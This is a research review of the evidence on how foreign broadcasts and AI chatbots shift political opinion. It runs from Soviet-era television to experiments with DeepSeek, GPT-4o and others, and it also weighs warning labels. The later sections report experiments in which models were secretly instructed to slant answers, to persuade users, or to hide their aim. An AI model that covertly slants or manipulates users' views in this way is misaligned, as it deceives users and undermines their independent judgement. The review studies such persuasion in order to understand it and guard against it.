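Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Russian television helped pro-Russian parties and candidates overall in Ukraine's 2014 elections, because the region near the border had long supported such candidates. The broadcasts either had no effect on hostile voters or put them off. Their survey also showed that attitudes had changed, so the channels did more than get existing sympathisers to the polls.

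The overall result therefore depends on who lives within range. Suppose a broadcast moves sympathetic viewers 6 points towards Russia and hostile viewers 4 points away (invented numbers). In a town where 70% are sympathetic, average opinion moves 3 points towards Russia. In a town where only 30% are, it moves 1 point away. Anyone who applied the first town's result to the second would get the direction wrong, even though each group reacted the same way in both towns. The two groups also end up further apart in both towns. In *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire*, Peisakhin and Rozenas call this widening gap especially important for the United States and other countries, because it could make consensus harder to build in democracies.

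These results seem to contradict Coppock's finding that people of all views move in the same direction when they get persuasive information, but the two may be compatible because listeners also learn something about the broadcaster. A Croat who hears Serbian public radio play a song about a man accused of war crimes may reasonably conclude that Serbia hasn't changed. A Serb nationalist might well conclude the same thing from the song, and the two would react differently only because the Croat finds it alarming. On this account, a foreign source backfires when its content reveals an attitude that the audience has reason to fear, which is most likely during or after a war.

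### West German television in East Germany

Many scholars and officials believed that Western broadcasts had helped to bring down communism, and they often cited East Germany as an example. West German television reported on East German politics in the viewers' own language, and its advertisements and dramas showed a richer country. Kern and Hainmueller tested this belief with a once-secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In Dresden, 64% never watched West German television, compared with only 2% in the other districts, where 65% watched every day.

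The table gives their results on this report's scale of 0 to 100. The middle column simply compares people who watched with people who did not. The last column gives the estimated effect of watching, based on the difference between Dresden and the other districts and adjusted for age, sex and parents' occupations.

| Statement | Viewers compared with non-viewers | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
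| "I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview" | −2.6 | +6.8 |
| "I feel closely attached to East Germany" | −0.4 | +8.6 |
| Political power is exercised in ways that match my views | −0.5 | +6.4 |

A simple comparison of East Germans who watched West German television with those who didn't suggests that it barely changed support for the communist government. A better comparison suggests that it raised young people's support by 6 to 9 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The simple comparison probably hid this effect because people unhappy with the government were keener to watch. A survey comparing DeepSeek's users with non-users could go wrong in the same way.

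Kern and Hainmueller's main explanation is escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and West German entertainment made life there more bearable. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure options by about 10 points out of 100. Reports of Western unemployment and crime may also have put viewers off capitalism. Attachment to West Germany did fall by 4 or 5 points among viewers, but the drop could be due to chance.

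Exit visa applications support the survey's findings. In 1988, people in Dresden applied at more than twice the average rate of the eight districts. The pattern also held within the Dresden district, where counties without West German television had about 6 applications per 1,000 residents a year and those with at least partial reception had fewer than 3. Officials in the town of Weissenberg asked the authorities to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish, writing that people were more content and had withdrawn all their visa applications. The officials had a motive to exaggerate, but the national leadership, which lifted most restrictions on private dishes in August 1988, seems to have been persuaded.

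The study's weakness is that its estimate depends almost entirely on one district, Dresden. If people there were unhappier for some unrelated reason, the estimate would wrongly credit television for the greater contentment elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller got similar results from a 1984 survey and from 167 people in Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception, which makes this less likely. But people in Dresden may also have resented missing out on something that most of the country enjoyed. In that case, the results reflect the support a government loses by withholding a popular foreign service as much as the effect of watching it.

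Kern later looked for a direct effect of West German television on the revolution of 1989. The study, summarised on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011), matched counties without West German television to similar counties with it. Kern concluded that the broadcasts had not helped to spur the uprising, although they had carried news of the protests to viewers across the country.

The evidence that Western radio changed attitudes in the Soviet bloc is weaker than its reputation suggests. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, two American-funded stations, interviewed Eastern Europeans who were visiting the West, and studies using such interviews found that listeners held more pro-Western and pro-democratic views. But as Kern and Hainmueller point out, Soviet citizens who tuned in to Radio Liberty almost certainly differed from their neighbours beforehand. The interviews therefore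 can't show whether listening changed people's views, though the stations may still have had a large effect.

The escapism result also needs care when applied to chatbots. It compares having West German television with not having it, so it includes the effect of everything pleasant about the programmes. If ChatGPT and DeepSeek are equally enjoyable to use, any contentment they produce cancels out when one is compared with the other. The finding is relevant to how chatbots in general might affect support for governments, but it is little help in estimating the effect of slant.

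### NTV, a domestic comparison

NTV was a Russian channel rather than a foreign one, and it had no independent national rival. In the Russian parliamentary election of December 1999, it supported opposition parties, while state television backed the government. About three quarters of Russians could receive NTV. Enikolopov and colleagues estimate that it lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The government party averaged 25.6% where reception was good, so it might have won about 34% there without NTV. On that rough calculation, NTV reduced the party's vote in those areas by about a quarter.

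The working paper that Enikolopov and colleagues released in March 2009 reported a fall of 2.5 points, but by the 2010 version the figure was 8.9. The most likely reason is that the two figures measure different things. The 2009 summary compares areas "that had access and those that had no access" to NTV. Later summaries refer to "differential access", and the published appendix maps a predicted probability of reception for each district. An estimate based on that probability gives the effect of going from no chance of receiving NTV to certain reception, and most districts were probably somewhere in between. If the districts counted as having access had an average probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.5 (invented figures), an effect of 8.9 points for the full step would appear as a gap of only 2.7 points between the two groups.

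This explanation is an inference from the wording, and other changes to the method may have contributed. The appendix shows that such changes can matter, since the estimated effects on three of the four parties that NTV supported or opposed roughly doubled when the researchers stopped comparing districts within the same region.

### Why the published effects are probably too large

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a clear effect than one that doesn't, and this inflates published estimates when studies are small. If a station's true effect were 1 percentage point and every study of it had a standard error of 1 point, only about one study in six would find a statistically significant increase. Those studies would report an average effect of 2.5 points, even if every researcher had been careful and honest. This could easily happen in a study like the Croatian one, where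 only 16 villages received the signal.

Journals also favor surprising results. The finding that capitalist television helped sustain a communist government contradicted what most experts believed, and so did Kern's finding that the television had not helped the revolution. A null result is easier to publish when it contradicts a popular belief. A study showing that Austrian radio has no effect on Swiss voters would be much harder to publish, and probably nobody would start it.

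This second bias, in the choice of places to study, may be the larger one. Croatia had been through a war with Serbia, and Russia had just annexed Crimea when Ukraine voted. DellaVigna and colleagues also cite research on radio hate speech and killings during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Researchers had good reason to expect the media to matter in these places, so the results are probably a poor guide to a politically quiet year in Brazil. It seems reasonable to halve the published effects before applying them to ordinary conditions, although that factor is a judgement rather than a measurement.

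### What decides the size and direction

The audience's earlier views seem to affect mainly the direction in which broadcasts move them. In Ukraine, people with firm views mostly moved further the way they already leaned. In Croatia, though, the effect tended to be smaller in the villages that had suffered most in the war, probably because people there were already so nationalist that the radio could change little. How far people move also depends on whether their views are new or weak. The government party that NTV attacked hadn't stood in the 1995 election, so few voters can have had a settled loyalty to it.

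Most users of a foreign chatbot don't resemble any of these audiences. A Kenyan who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan has probably never fought over the issue, felt threatened by it or voted on it. Weak opinions are presumably easier to change and less likely to cause a backlash, but they also affect fewer votes. The Croatian and Ukrainian results apply better to people in Taiwan, or to Muslims in Malaysia who care about the Uyghurs. An answer that repeats Beijing's position might well make them more hostile to China.

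The size of the effect depends on what other news sources people have. In the 2009 version of the NTV study, the channel had less influence on people who used other sources of political news and on people who knew more about politics. Chatbot users in most countries can ask a rival model for free, whereas Russians in 1999 had no other independent national channel. The closest modern parallel to NTV may be an American chatbot in a country where the state controls the press, since it could be the only source that openly describes the government's failures. But the parallel is imperfect, because American models tend to describe governments more favourably in the national language where the press is less free, as Waight and colleagues found.

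Hours of exposure differ even more. NTV had a larger effect on retired people, who watched far more television than people with jobs. In Croatia, the average person listened to the radio for about four hours a day, and 32% of those interviewed in villages with reception heard Serbian radio at least weekly. Suppose one of these listeners heard an hour of its news and talk each week (an assumed figure). Since 9% of coverage was about neighbouring countries, they would hear nearly five hours a year on the subjects most likely to change their views. Someone who asks DeepSeek one question a year about Taiwan spends perhaps three minutes reading the answer, about a hundredth of that time.

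The effect doesn't necessarily shrink by the same factor, because radio often plays in the background, while a person who has just typed a question is paying attention to the answer. But a 4% persuasion rate after years of listening gives little reason to expect as large an effect from a single answer.

People often encountered political content because it came with something else they wanted. Croats tuned in largely for music, including songs by popular Yugoslav-era singers whose work Croatia restricted, and East Germans watched mainly for entertainment. People likewise go to chatbots for homework help and translation. But a radio listener waiting for the next song hears the news bulletin in between, while a student who asks DeepSeek about photosynthesis gets an answer about photosynthesis. Using a chatbot for ordinary tasks therefore doesn't expose people to its politics unless the model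 inserts official wording into its answers.

### How a chatbot differs from a station

Serbian public radio made programmes for Serbs in Serbia, and Croats overheard them. Similarly, developers train Chinese models to satisfy a regulator at home, and people abroad then use them. But a station sends everyone the same programme, while a chatbot can change its answer according to the language of the question and what it knows about the user. Ozerov found that Chinese models were less pro-China in English than in Chinese, and generally less pro-China when told they were in the United States.

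This kind of adjustment should make backfire rarer, because people likely to object get a milder answer. The strongest slant goes to people who write in Chinese, some of whom will already sympathise with Beijing, and it may affect them most if they respond as pro-Russian Ukrainians did. But language is a crude guide to sympathy, because Taiwanese critics of Beijing also write in Chinese. Models give slightly milder answers in Traditional characters, but these may still annoy such critics.

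A broadcaster also chooses the subject. Serbian radio could remind people in Croatia of the war by talking about war crimes every evening, whether or not they wanted to hear about them. A chatbot mostly answers questions, so it has much less power to decide what people think about. CEIAS recorded exceptions, in which a question about Australia's foreign policy produced an answer about the Communist Party of China, but these were uncommon in English outside the most sensitive topics. People who ask a chatbot a question, though, usually want to know the answer and may have nothing to compare it with.

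Villagers who heard the same programme could discuss it and reinforce one another's anger, and some painted slogans in public, which could have influenced people who never listened. A village's vote results include these indirect effects, but the persuasion rate counts them all as effects on listeners, so it probably overstates the radio's effect on each one. Chatbot conversations are private, so two neighbours may never learn that they asked the same question, and they may have got different answers.

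Audiences also generally knew whose station they were hearing. Croats could recognize Serbian radio by its accent and folk songs, and Ukrainians in 2014 knew that Russian television presented Russia's side. The backlash probably depended on this, because listeners learn something about Serbia from a song about a Serbian commander only if they know that Serbs chose to play it. Someone who asks NurAI about Xinjiang may not know that the answer comes from a Chinese model, and DeepSeek presents even its own app as a helpful assistant rather than a government source. Users hostile to China have less to react against when the source of an answer isn't obvious, so such answers could persuade some people who would have switched off a Chinese radio station, as long as the wording doesn't reveal the source.

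## Whether people discount a message they know is foreign

People who know that a chatbot comes from a rival country might trust it less and so be less influenced by its slant. The backlash against Serbian radio in Croatia seems to support this idea, but listeners may have been reacting to the songs and news as much as to the station's nationality. Experiments in which researchers choose both the message and the source can help separate their effects.

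### State videos in 19 countries

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people discount foreign propaganda, using real videos from the Chinese and American governments. If people discounted it heavily, videos with a government's name on them would change few minds. A member of the research team describes the experiment in *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (The Diplomat, 2024).

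The 6,276 participants lived in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Saudi Arabia and Canada. Each was randomly assigned two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. The Chinese videos had clear source labels and were accurate but one-sided. They presented the Communist Party as a government that responds to its citizens and has lifted millions out of poverty. The American videos focused on civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

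| Videos watched | Prefer China's political model to America's | Prefer China's economic model to America's |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese and one American | 32% | 40% |

The American videos had a smaller effect, perhaps because most people already preferred the American political model. Shown on their own, they raised preference for it by 8 percentage points, according to *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023).

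The group that saw one video from each country still moved towards China, so the American video didn't cancel out the Chinese one. But this group saw only half as much Chinese material. If each Chinese video added 19 points, one alone would have raised the political figure to 35%, and the American video would have lowered it by only 3 points. The American video probably had a larger effect than that, because the first Chinese video is likely to add more than the second.

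Clear labels therefore didn't stop the Chinese videos from persuading people. No group saw the same videos without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels weakened the effect.

The jump from 16% to 54% makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), the version published in a political science journal, describes the average respondent as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Many people probably started near the middle, and many knew little about China. Mazzocco notes that among those who saw only nature videos, 43% thought China had a democratic political system and 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech. The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America and less well in Europe, North America and the Middle East.

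The result is better read as an upper limit on the effect of such videos in ordinary life. The videos won over 38 of every 84 people who didn't already prefer China's political model, a persuasion rate of about 45%. The rate for Serbian radio was about 4%, measured in votes rather than stated preferences. Participants in the experiment had to watch the videos. In ordinary life, the people whom CGTN, China's international broadcaster, persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it, according to research by Egami and colleagues. Participants also answered straight after watching, before they could forget the videos or hear a reply to them.

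The objection about choice is weaker for chatbots. Someone who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan will normally read the answer, even if they would never watch a Chinese news channel.

### Influencers and state media on a copy of TikTok

Two members of the same team later ran a study that let most viewers skip videos. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos from Chinese state media. Others included videos by pro-China influencers, who praise the country but aren't openly tied to its government, and the rest had only unrelated videos. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video in full, while the others could scroll past any video.

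Among people free to scroll, influencer videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 on a four-point scale (about 7 points out of 100), while state media lowered it by 0.09 (about 3 points). The effects were similar among people who had to watch everything (up 0.17 and down 0.09), although in that smaller group the fall could be due to chance. Influencers also improved opinions of China's economy, culture and political system, while state media changed none of these and left viewers angrier.

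Viewers didn't avoid the state videos. They watched 27% of the average state video, compared with 28% of the average influencer video and 20% of the average video from popular entertainment accounts. Any protection must therefore have come from how they reacted to what they saw.

Incerti and colleagues say that their design can't separate the messenger from the message, so the results don't establish that Americans discount a message when they know it comes from the Chinese state. The two sets of videos also had different content. The influencers showed electric cars, high-speed trains and city skylines at night, while the state channels showed the foreign ministry attacking American tariffs and Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. The state video with the most negative estimate showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, which hints that the messenger matters. This evidence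 is weak because people who saw that video also saw other state videos.

The content may also explain why state media backfired here but succeeded in the 19 countries, where the earlier videos mostly praised China's achievements. The audience may matter too, since the 19 countries didn't include the United States, where people have more reason to see China as a rival.

At the end, participants could sign a petition that commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen killings and condemned the Chinese government. Neither kind of video detectably changed how many signed. Perhaps the warm feeling the influencers produced was too shallow to affect behaviour. Or perhaps people who had just watched a video about electric cars saw no reason to change their minds about the killings. Either way, a 7-point rise in general favourability doesn't show that people have adopted Beijing's position on a particular issue.

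All participants learned before joining that they might see content from the Chinese government. The influencers still persuaded them, so a general notice was not enough to prevent the effect.

### When people disagree about whether a source is foreign

A longer experiment in Taiwan shows that people may disagree about which sources are foreign. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) studied the *China Times*, a Taiwanese outlet whose owner has large business interests in China. For two weeks before the 2020 election, randomly chosen participants had access to a website with the outlet's political news. They earned about five dollars if they averaged three minutes a day on it. Every article carried the outlet's name.

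Access to the site made people 12 percentage points more likely to switch to the presidential candidate Beijing favoured. People who got the outlet's entertainment news under the same name switched about as often as people who got no website. The political articles therefore caused the change, and seeing the outlet's name on them didn't prevent it. More than half of the original participants didn't complete the final survey. When Kao assumed that reading the site had no effect on them, the overall effect was smaller but still there.

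Those who moved towards the candidate were mainly people without a party and people already friendly to China. Voters sceptical of China didn't, and some evidence suggests they moved away, as hostile television audiences did in Ukraine. Participants friendly to China were also much less likely than sceptics to call the outlet "red media", a Taiwanese term for outlets under Beijing's influence. If people decide whether a source is foreign partly by whether they agree with it, those most open to its slant will be the least suspicious of it. However, Kao asked whether the outlet was "red media" after the two weeks of reading, so the articles may have influenced the answers.

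### One chatbot with two nationalities

The most direct test for chatbots kept the model the same and changed only its stated nationality. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst introduced 403 American adults to a new chatbot (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Half read that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants spent three rounds debating the chatbot on one of two claims, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The researchers instructed the model to argue against each participant's initial view.

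On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, the average answer rose from 25 to 36, a shift of 0.59 standard deviations (d = 0.59). The shift did not differ detectably between the two labels, although everyone in the final sample could recall the chatbot's name and country. Participants also conceded points to both chatbots at about the same rate, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin.

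Before the debate, participants had less trust in the honesty and good intentions of the chatbot labeled Chinese than of the one labeled American (d = 0.26), but they thought the two were equally competent. People seem able to doubt a chatbot's motives and still accept its arguments, perhaps because they judge each argument by whether it sounds right.

The result is weaker evidence than "no difference" suggests, because Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than d = 0.28. Their published figures imply this is about 5 points, or nearly half of the total shift. If a Chinese label had made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive, the shift would have fallen by less than 3 points, which a trial of this size could easily have missed.

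The trial also had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so part of the shift may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually extreme answers to be followed by more moderate ones. The scale went up in steps of 20 and had no neutral option, so someone torn between 20 and 40 might choose 20 the first time and 40 the second without having changed their view. Because the chatbot always argued against the starting view, this drift would look like persuasion. It would affect both labels about equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes the 5-point limit less reassuring. If, hypothetically, 4 of the 10 points were drift, only 6 would be persuasion, and the trial could not rule out that a label removes most of those 6.

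The trial is also limited by its topics, since only one of the two was political and neither was openly disputed between China and the United States. Participants had no obvious reason to think a Chinese company would want to change Americans' minds about social media. They might react quite differently if ZhengheAI argued that Taiwan belongs to China. ZhengheAI was also actually an American model and wrote like one, and it argued because the researchers told it to. The trial therefore shows little about how people respond to a real Chinese model's ordinary answers.

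### Why a warning may work where a label does not

Warnings about persuasion have had clearer effects than labels. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can make mistakes, have motives beyond informing people, present only one side of an issue, and be prompted to "persuade or manipulate". Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no significant difference.

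That percentage is easier to remember than the effect in points, which was only about 2 out of 100 when Orchinik and Rand pooled the results that way. But some of the change among people who got no warning may be regression to the mean, in which case the warning blocked more than half of the real persuasion.

Other researchers have tried different wordings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. They instructed ChatGPT to correct the misconception truthfully.

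| What participants read | Effect on persuasion | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | None detected (a shift of 13.1 points, against 12.6 without it) | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| A note that AI can be biased despite developers' efforts | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| A note that ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 23% smaller | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
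| The same note, plus the links of OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 28% smaller | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| A general warning that models can have instructions to persuade | 46% smaller | Orchinik and Rand |
| The chatbot's actual instructions, including its aim and an order to hide it | About half (6.3 points) | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The "AI-generated" label probably failed because it gave people no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. But labels can also fail when the information is new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with written policy messages whose author readers couldn't easily identify. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages persuaded them just as much. The nationality of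 Liu and colleagues' invented chatbot was also new information.

The warnings that worked gave people reason to think the chatbot was trying to get something from them or was against their side. Psychologists have long argued that when people recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them, they resist it more and look for what the other side would say instead of just following the argument. Consistent with this, participants who read the stronger note about ChatGPT's bias wrote and argued more, and British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing.

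People who are told only that a model was "developed by a Chinese company" must work out the motive themselves. They need to know that Chinese law restricts what the model can say, realise that their question falls under those restrictions, and conclude that the answer may be incomplete. This is easy for a Taiwanese voter who asks about Taiwan's status, much harder for a Kenyan who asks about Xinjiang, and nearly impossible for a Malaysian who doesn't know that NurAI runs on a Chinese model.

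Warnings don't always work, even when people believe them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. But the warning didn't reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The study had no comparison group with a more balanced chatbot, so it isn't clear how much influence a warning could have removed.

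People may find it harder to discount flattery than a political argument, because they want the flattery to be true. If so, a warning about a foreign chatbot might have the least effect on users who already agree with its slant. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation across political topics, but their models nearly always argued against the user's existing view, so their experiments don't settle this.

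### Whether disclosing the origin would protect users

Requiring every chatbot to name the country where its model was developed would probably protect most users only a little. People with no strong view of that country would have no reason to read the answers differently. People who already distrust it might discount the answers or even shift their views in the opposite direction, but they need protection least. The EU's AI Act requires even less. Since August 2026 it has required that users be told they are talking to an AI, but this notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

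Disclosure would help more if it described the slant, for example by stating that the developer has to follow Chinese censorship rules and that answers about Taiwan, Xinjiang or Tiananmen may leave out important facts. The experiments suggest that a good warning removes between a quarter and a half of a chatbot's persuasive effect. But nearly all of that evidence comes from models instructed to persuade, and a warning that the model is trying to persuade fits them better than it fits default answers. Researchers have also tested default answers, but without a warning about the developer's country.

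A warning also can't supply a fact that an answer leaves out. In that case, it can at most prompt the user to check another source.

Warnings can also do harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting participants' misconceptions, so those who grew suspicious of it kept more of them. Without a warning, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning. A notice on every answer from a Chinese model could likewise make people doubt accurate answers about chemistry or tax, and they would probably soon stop reading it. It would make more sense to show the notice only for questions on subjects where audits have found a slant, with a link to another source beside it.

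## What experiments show about chatbots that are not told to persuade

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually want information, and nobody has told the model to change their minds. Most persuasion trials, however, instruct the model to persuade, probably because this produces larger effects that are easier to detect. The few trials that have tested ordinary answers suggest that a model's default slant can shift opinion on an unfamiliar subject by perhaps 2 or 3 points out of 100, and that models with similar defaults have similar effects.

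### Policy discussions with six ordinary models

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the trial closest to everyday use, compared five American models with a Chinese one. It randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or the Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic with their model, while the control group talked to it about travel. The 65 policy proposals concerned taxes, welfare benefits, voting rules, climate and how chatbots should behave.

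The models' only standing instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or company. Participants therefore encountered each model's default values and couldn't react to its country of origin. They opened with an editable message asking the model to be a discussion partner. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said afterwards that the discussion had changed their views.

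Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The average individual change was 0.94 for proposals on American politics and 1.30 for proposals about chatbots. These changes equal about 9 and 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which sounds like a large effect.

But these figures measure how far each person moved in either direction. If one person moves from 4 to 5 and another from 6 to 5, the average individual change is 1 point, although the group's average stays at 5. People also answer the same question a little differently each time. If each answer varied at random around a fixed view, with a standard deviation of a little over 0.8, the average change would be 0.94 without anyone changing their mind.

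People who discussed a policy changed their views more than those who talked about travel, so some of the change came from discussing the policy. Their average opinion also tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. The travel group's did not. People were probably responding in part to information about the policies, which any good model would supply. That learning is an effect of using a chatbot, but it cancels out when two chatbots are compared.

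DeepSeek was a foreign model for these participants, so the trial comes close to measuring how much a foreign model's built-in values shift users' political views. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models. When they tested each of the 12 topics separately, the models differed only on American emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

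This doesn't prove that the models have equal effects. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. With groups that small, two models would have to differ by about 5 points out of 100 on a typical proposal before the difference could be distinguished from chance, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected.

The choice of topics limits the result even more. Chinese and Western models give similar answers about taxes, welfare and climate, so they should have similar effects on users' views of those topics. None of the proposals touched on Taiwan, Xinjiang, Tiananmen or anything else that China censors. The nearest was a proposal that chatbots should present the trade-offs on a topic from the country that created them. The trial is therefore decent evidence that DeepSeek doesn't shift Americans' views on domestic policy much differently from ChatGPT, but it didn't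 cover the topics where the two models' answers differ most.

Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict how far the models shifted their views. They rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, but there was no detectable difference in the two models' influence. A foreign company that makes a more likeable chatbot may win more users without shifting each user's views any further.

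Opinions also spread out slightly after the conversations (by about 0.1 on the 0 to 10 scale), whereas deliberative polls had brought them closer together. The researchers could not clearly distinguish this increase from what happened in the travel group. They suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear. If so, ordinary chatbots would partly reinforce what users already believe, and a model's own slant would have less effect on people who disagree with it.

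Ordinary models also influenced voting preferences in an earlier experiment by Potter and colleagues. According to *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the models leaned towards the Democrats, and five exchanges with one could shift undecided American voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points. Undecided voters are probably easier to move than most people, so the average effect across all users should be smaller.

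### A chatbot's history compared with Wikipedia's

A good way to measure the effect of a slant gap is to give some people the model's answer and others what they might have read instead. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, with 1,912 Americans and two little-known historical events. The events were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

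Participants read summaries of both events that were taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. Some of the GPT-4o summaries had the model's default framing, and others had a liberal or conservative framing that the researchers had requested. All of them were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

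People who read Wikipedia scored 3.47 on average, and those who read GPT-4o's default summaries scored 3.57. The difference of 0.10 equals 2.5 points out of 100, or 0.14 standard deviations. Compared with Wikipedia, deliberately liberal summaries raised the average to 3.67 and conservative ones lowered it to 3.36. The default summaries had about half the effect of the liberal ones.

Many people who ask a chatbot about a 1919 strike would otherwise have read Wikipedia, so the difference between the two groups is close to the effect of switching from Wikipedia to the chatbot, even if Wikipedia isn't neutral.

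The estimate is imprecise, though. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly 5 points. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summaries when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further statistical analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect. The deliberately liberal summaries, by contrast, moved all three groups. The default effect is plausible and in the expected direction, but the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies much on the exact figure.

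The study probably found an effect partly because the events it used were not well known. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell had expected to find no effect, and that he thinks well-known events such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have shown no shift because people already have firm views about them. A Kenyan who asks DeepSeek about Xinjiang for the first time is in much the same position as an American reading about the Seattle strike, while a Taiwanese voter who asks about Taiwan's status is more like an American reading about September 11.

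In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many events similar to these two, including anti-union protests and race riots. It did so even without the main experiment's instruction to write as a historian and teacher. But readers saw summaries of only the two events, and only one model wrote them.

### Models with a hidden slant

Several researchers have added a slant to a model without telling participants. These models are less like ordinary default models because the researchers chose the slant and made it strong, but participants often used them as they would in ordinary life.

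Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used hidden instructions to make one version of GPT-3.5 liberal and another conservative, and left a third neutral. Each of 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, learned about two obscure political topics by talking to one version. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support. Another was the Lacey Act, a 1900 law that protects wildlife and that liberals tend to support. About four fifths of first messages only asked what the topic was, so most people used the model like a search engine.

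The slanted models shifted opinions even among people in the opposing party. On the topics conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative change in opinion compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal version had about 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal change. On the topics liberals usually support, the conservative version had a larger effect on both parties, with odds about four times as high.

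The liberal version, however, had no more effect than the neutral one on the topics liberals support. The neutral version had already moved people of both parties in a liberal direction. That looks like the effect of GPT-3.5's default values, although people might have become more favorable to an obscure wildlife law after reading any clear explanation of it. No group answered the questions twice without talking to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the two explanations.

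In a second task, participants acted as mayors and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then got feedback from the model and could revise their budgets. Democrats who used the conservative version moved about 8% of the money from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal version moved about the same amount the other way. These figures don't account for how much people changed their budgets after talking to the neutral version, so they may overstate the effect of the slant.

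The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques in the budget task, but the conservative version emphasised safety and security more, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and equality more. A model's ordinary defaults can work in the same way. A model that describes Xinjiang mainly in terms of roads, jobs and security can leave a favourable impression without being told to persuade.

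Slightly more than half of the people who used a slanted version recognised that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its influence by about a quarter. Learning that a bias is directed against their own side may make people resist it more than simply noticing a bias does. But Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign who noticed the bias, and with only 299 participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

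The trial's slanted versions also took a stance much more often than most default models do. The neutral version declined to take one on 76% of the questions in the Political Compass test, while the conservative version declined on 6% and the liberal version on none. The trial is therefore better evidence that a slanted chatbot can influence people without arguing openly than of how much a typical model's default slant influences them.

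### Writing with a slanted assistant

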